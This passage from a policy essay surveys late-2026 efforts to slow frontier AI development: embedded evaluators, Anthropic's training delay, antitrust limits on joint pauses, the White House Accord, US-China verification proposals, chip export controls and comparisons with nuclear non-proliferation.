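| Step | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each leading company | Each company separately | METR has started at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to do the same |
| Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The leading companies, with government support | Six companies have agreed on safety controls but no limit |
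| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Above all the United States and China | Steps towards a hotline for AI incidents |

The first step is the easiest because no company has to wait for another. It also makes the other two possible, since the evaluators could check whether companies were keeping to a common limit.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposed five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that compliance with such a law should not protect companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter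 on AI, agrees with him on both this and letting states pass stricter laws. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that racing for the lead is a good way to spread them.

Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay and that it could last longer. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, six weeks would use up half of it, so the delay was a real sacrifice. But if the company continued its experiments during the delay, it built up a small software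 overhang.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland and colleagues suggested a similar rule with a wait of about nine months. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step.

Within a day of the September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access. Constantin (2026) adds in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk's post did not commit his company to anything.

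OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that something is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said that older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models. This practice resembles conditional access to compute, except that OpenAI judges its own case and nobody else can withhold the chips.

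### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow down together could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

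The antitrust risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract among the developers is the riskiest version. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce its competitors' output. The commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause effective would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

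Courts may not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument based on catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of lawsuits and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to.

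Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety discussions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree on how fast to develop models are also agreeing on how hard to compete. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to begin. That is true of OpenAI's own safety cases, but in November it also proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which would be an agreement among competitors not to build better models.

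An earlier article in Lawfare suggested a less drastic remedy, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A similar remedy would be harder in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. According to Constantin, the Commission's only informal protection for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability.

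Felstead prefers a law that requires companies to stop at defined thresholds, because companies obeying a law aren't conspiring with each other. This argument favours mandatory compute limits over voluntary ones. If California's SB 27 capped every large developer's research compute, for example, the companies would not need to negotiate the cap with each other.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

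- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them

None of the accord's four layers limits compute, requires companies to report how they use their chips, or sets conditions on access to a cluster. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, have not signed it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

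Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the message to the industry as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get. In the earlier example's terms, the auditors might raise the chance of detection, but the only penalty is embarrassment, which is so close to no penalty that even certain detection would not deter violations.

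The accord could still be a useful start. It commits fierce competitors to the same kind of outside audit, and a later law could add penalties and a check on compute. There is also some public pressure to go further. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### The United States, China and wider agreements

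AI was at the top of the agenda as Trump prepared to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). During the state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline can prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't restrict what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial nuclear test ban that August. They didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

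Twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. They want governments to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For instance, an inspector could check the claim that "this cluster did no training in March", but "AI will stay under human control" is too vague. The paper describes three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say that some of these methods are more mature than others, and that the United States and China would have to develop them in ways both trust.

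Joint development is important because a monitoring device designed only by American engineers would look to China like a means of espionage, and one designed only by Chinese engineers would look the same to the United States. Developing it together would be slower, but each side could check that the device recorded only what it was meant to.

Martin and Kelly (2026) present a treaty model in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security. They argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how developers build and deploy frontier AI. This seems right for a company in a country that enforces the treaty, but more doubtful for a state that runs its own clusters, since Ansari found no existing method of monitoring inference that was adequate against a state.

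Three international proposals made in November would not, as announced, limit compute. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. His office says Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

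### The export controls now in force

Governments have used their control of the chip supply chain on a large scale only once, to restrict China's access. The American export controls are meant to preserve a military and technological advantage, and they impose no safety conditions. But they are still the best evidence of what control over chips can achieve.

| What the controls cover | Current rule for China |
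|---|---|
| The fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's B200 | Sellers need a licence, which the government normally refuses |
| Chips up to roughly the level of the H200 | Licences case by case since January 2026, with conditions |
| Chips abroad that provide significant compute to Chinese companies | Suppliers need a licence since November 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines | Broad restrictions, with help from the Netherlands and other allies |

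The dividing line for chips is a total processing performance of 21,000, together with a limit on memory speed. An H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100, scores about 15,800, and a B200 scores about 36,000. Sellers of chips below the line must show that American customers have enough supply, and can ship to China no more than half as much as they sell in the United States.

US chip export rules have changed often, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit them. The first version, in October 2022, covered fast chips that also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and sold it in China until the government extended the rules to cover it a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

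The controls have probably greatly reduced the amount of compute in China. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world total, and a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. But some of the gap would exist without the controls, because American cloud companies have much more to spend. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

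The effect on capabilities looks much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that China was only about six months behind in 2025, although American companies had many times as much compute. Distillation, rented chips and smuggling all help Chinese developers keep up. The roughly 40,000 H200s that have reached China legally could alone complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days.

### Do export controls help or hurt an agreement?

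Supporters think the controls give the United States more time to work on safety. By the calculation at the start of this section, a country that slows down alone can delay AI by no more than its lead, so each extra month of lead gives it another month it can use for safety work. If the controls also slow China, the United States can slow down for longer. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors. He and Mowshowitz both support three bills: the Chip Security Act; the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment; and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips.

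Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions the value of a lead. He asks which capabilities it should cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. Most of these questions don't undermine the argument that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious, because the lead need only cover dangerous capabilities. But the argument holds only if the leader uses the time that way, and a government that sees AI as a race may use it to get further ahead.

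A second argument for the controls is that the United States could offer to relax them in a negotiation. China would presumably accept stricter inspections if it could buy better chips in return. But this offer is useful only if the government is able to relax the controls, and the AI Overwatch Act would make that harder. So people who want to use the controls as leverage and people who want to keep them permanently support the same bills for incompatible reasons.

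Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own supply of chips, which would eventually leave no one able to use the chokepoint. DeepSeek's large order from Huawei shows that even a company that would like Western hardware is adapting. Yet China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and would surely have continued without them. Relaxing the controls would take some customers away from Huawei but probably wouldn't end the programme.

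The timing is awkward for a safety agreement because China depends most on foreign chips and chipmaking machines now, when nobody has agreed on limits or finished the tools to verify them. By the 2030s, when chips with reliable metering might be common, Chinese factories may be able to supply an undeclared project of any size. Restrictions on chipmaking machines delay that more directly than restrictions on chips do, and they don't take hardware away from existing Chinese developers. A government that cared mainly about a future treaty could therefore relax the chip restrictions and keep the machine restrictions, though this would reduce its lead today.

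The US chip embargo also makes it harder for China to trust a safety treaty. Such a treaty would need chip registries and location checks, and the United States wants the same technology to enforce the embargo. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a registry they joined for safety would help the United States find and cut off their suppliers.

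### The comparison with nuclear materials

People who want an AI treaty often compare advanced chips with enriched uranium. Both are physical, scarce and hard to make. About a dozen countries enrich uranium, and the supply of the most advanced chips depends on even fewer companies. Large amounts of either require large industrial sites, which inspectors can visit. Governments also began controlling nuclear materials while the supply was concentrated, and supporters of compute controls want to do the same with chips.

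The physical requirements for AI make inspection much harder than it is for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. A bomb needs about as much today as it did in 1945. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three or more every year, so inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

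Uranium's enrichment level also indicates its intended use. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons need around 90%, and inspectors can find traces of illicit enrichment by wiping surfaces with a cloth. AI chips are harder to monitor because the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a prohibited model, and it leaves no residue. Chips are also spread throughout the economy, and the world's stock more than triples each year.

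AI models also differ from nuclear weapons in that a thief can copy a stolen model as often as the available chips allow. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-ready material within a month, but a covert cluster of the size assumed in Plan A could finish a large training run within a week.

The political record is more encouraging by some standards. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Most people would call that a success compared with the dozens of nuclear powers that some experts feared in the 1960s. But four exceptions to an AI agreement would be far too many if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could be fatal.

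The earlier failure of the Baruch Plan resembles the present dispute more closely. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused. China could raise a similar objection to any agreement that froze training while American companies kept the best models and most of the chips.

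Nuclear export controls also give countries a reason to cooperate, because those that accept IAEA inspections can normally buy reactors and fuel. China can't get the best chips by accepting inspections of its data centres, because the American rules aim to keep it behind no matter how it uses the chips. Under a treaty on the nuclear model, China could buy more advanced chips if it accepted verified limits on their use. The United States would have to give up part of the lead that its controls were meant to protect, and China would have to let foreign inspectors into its most important data centres.
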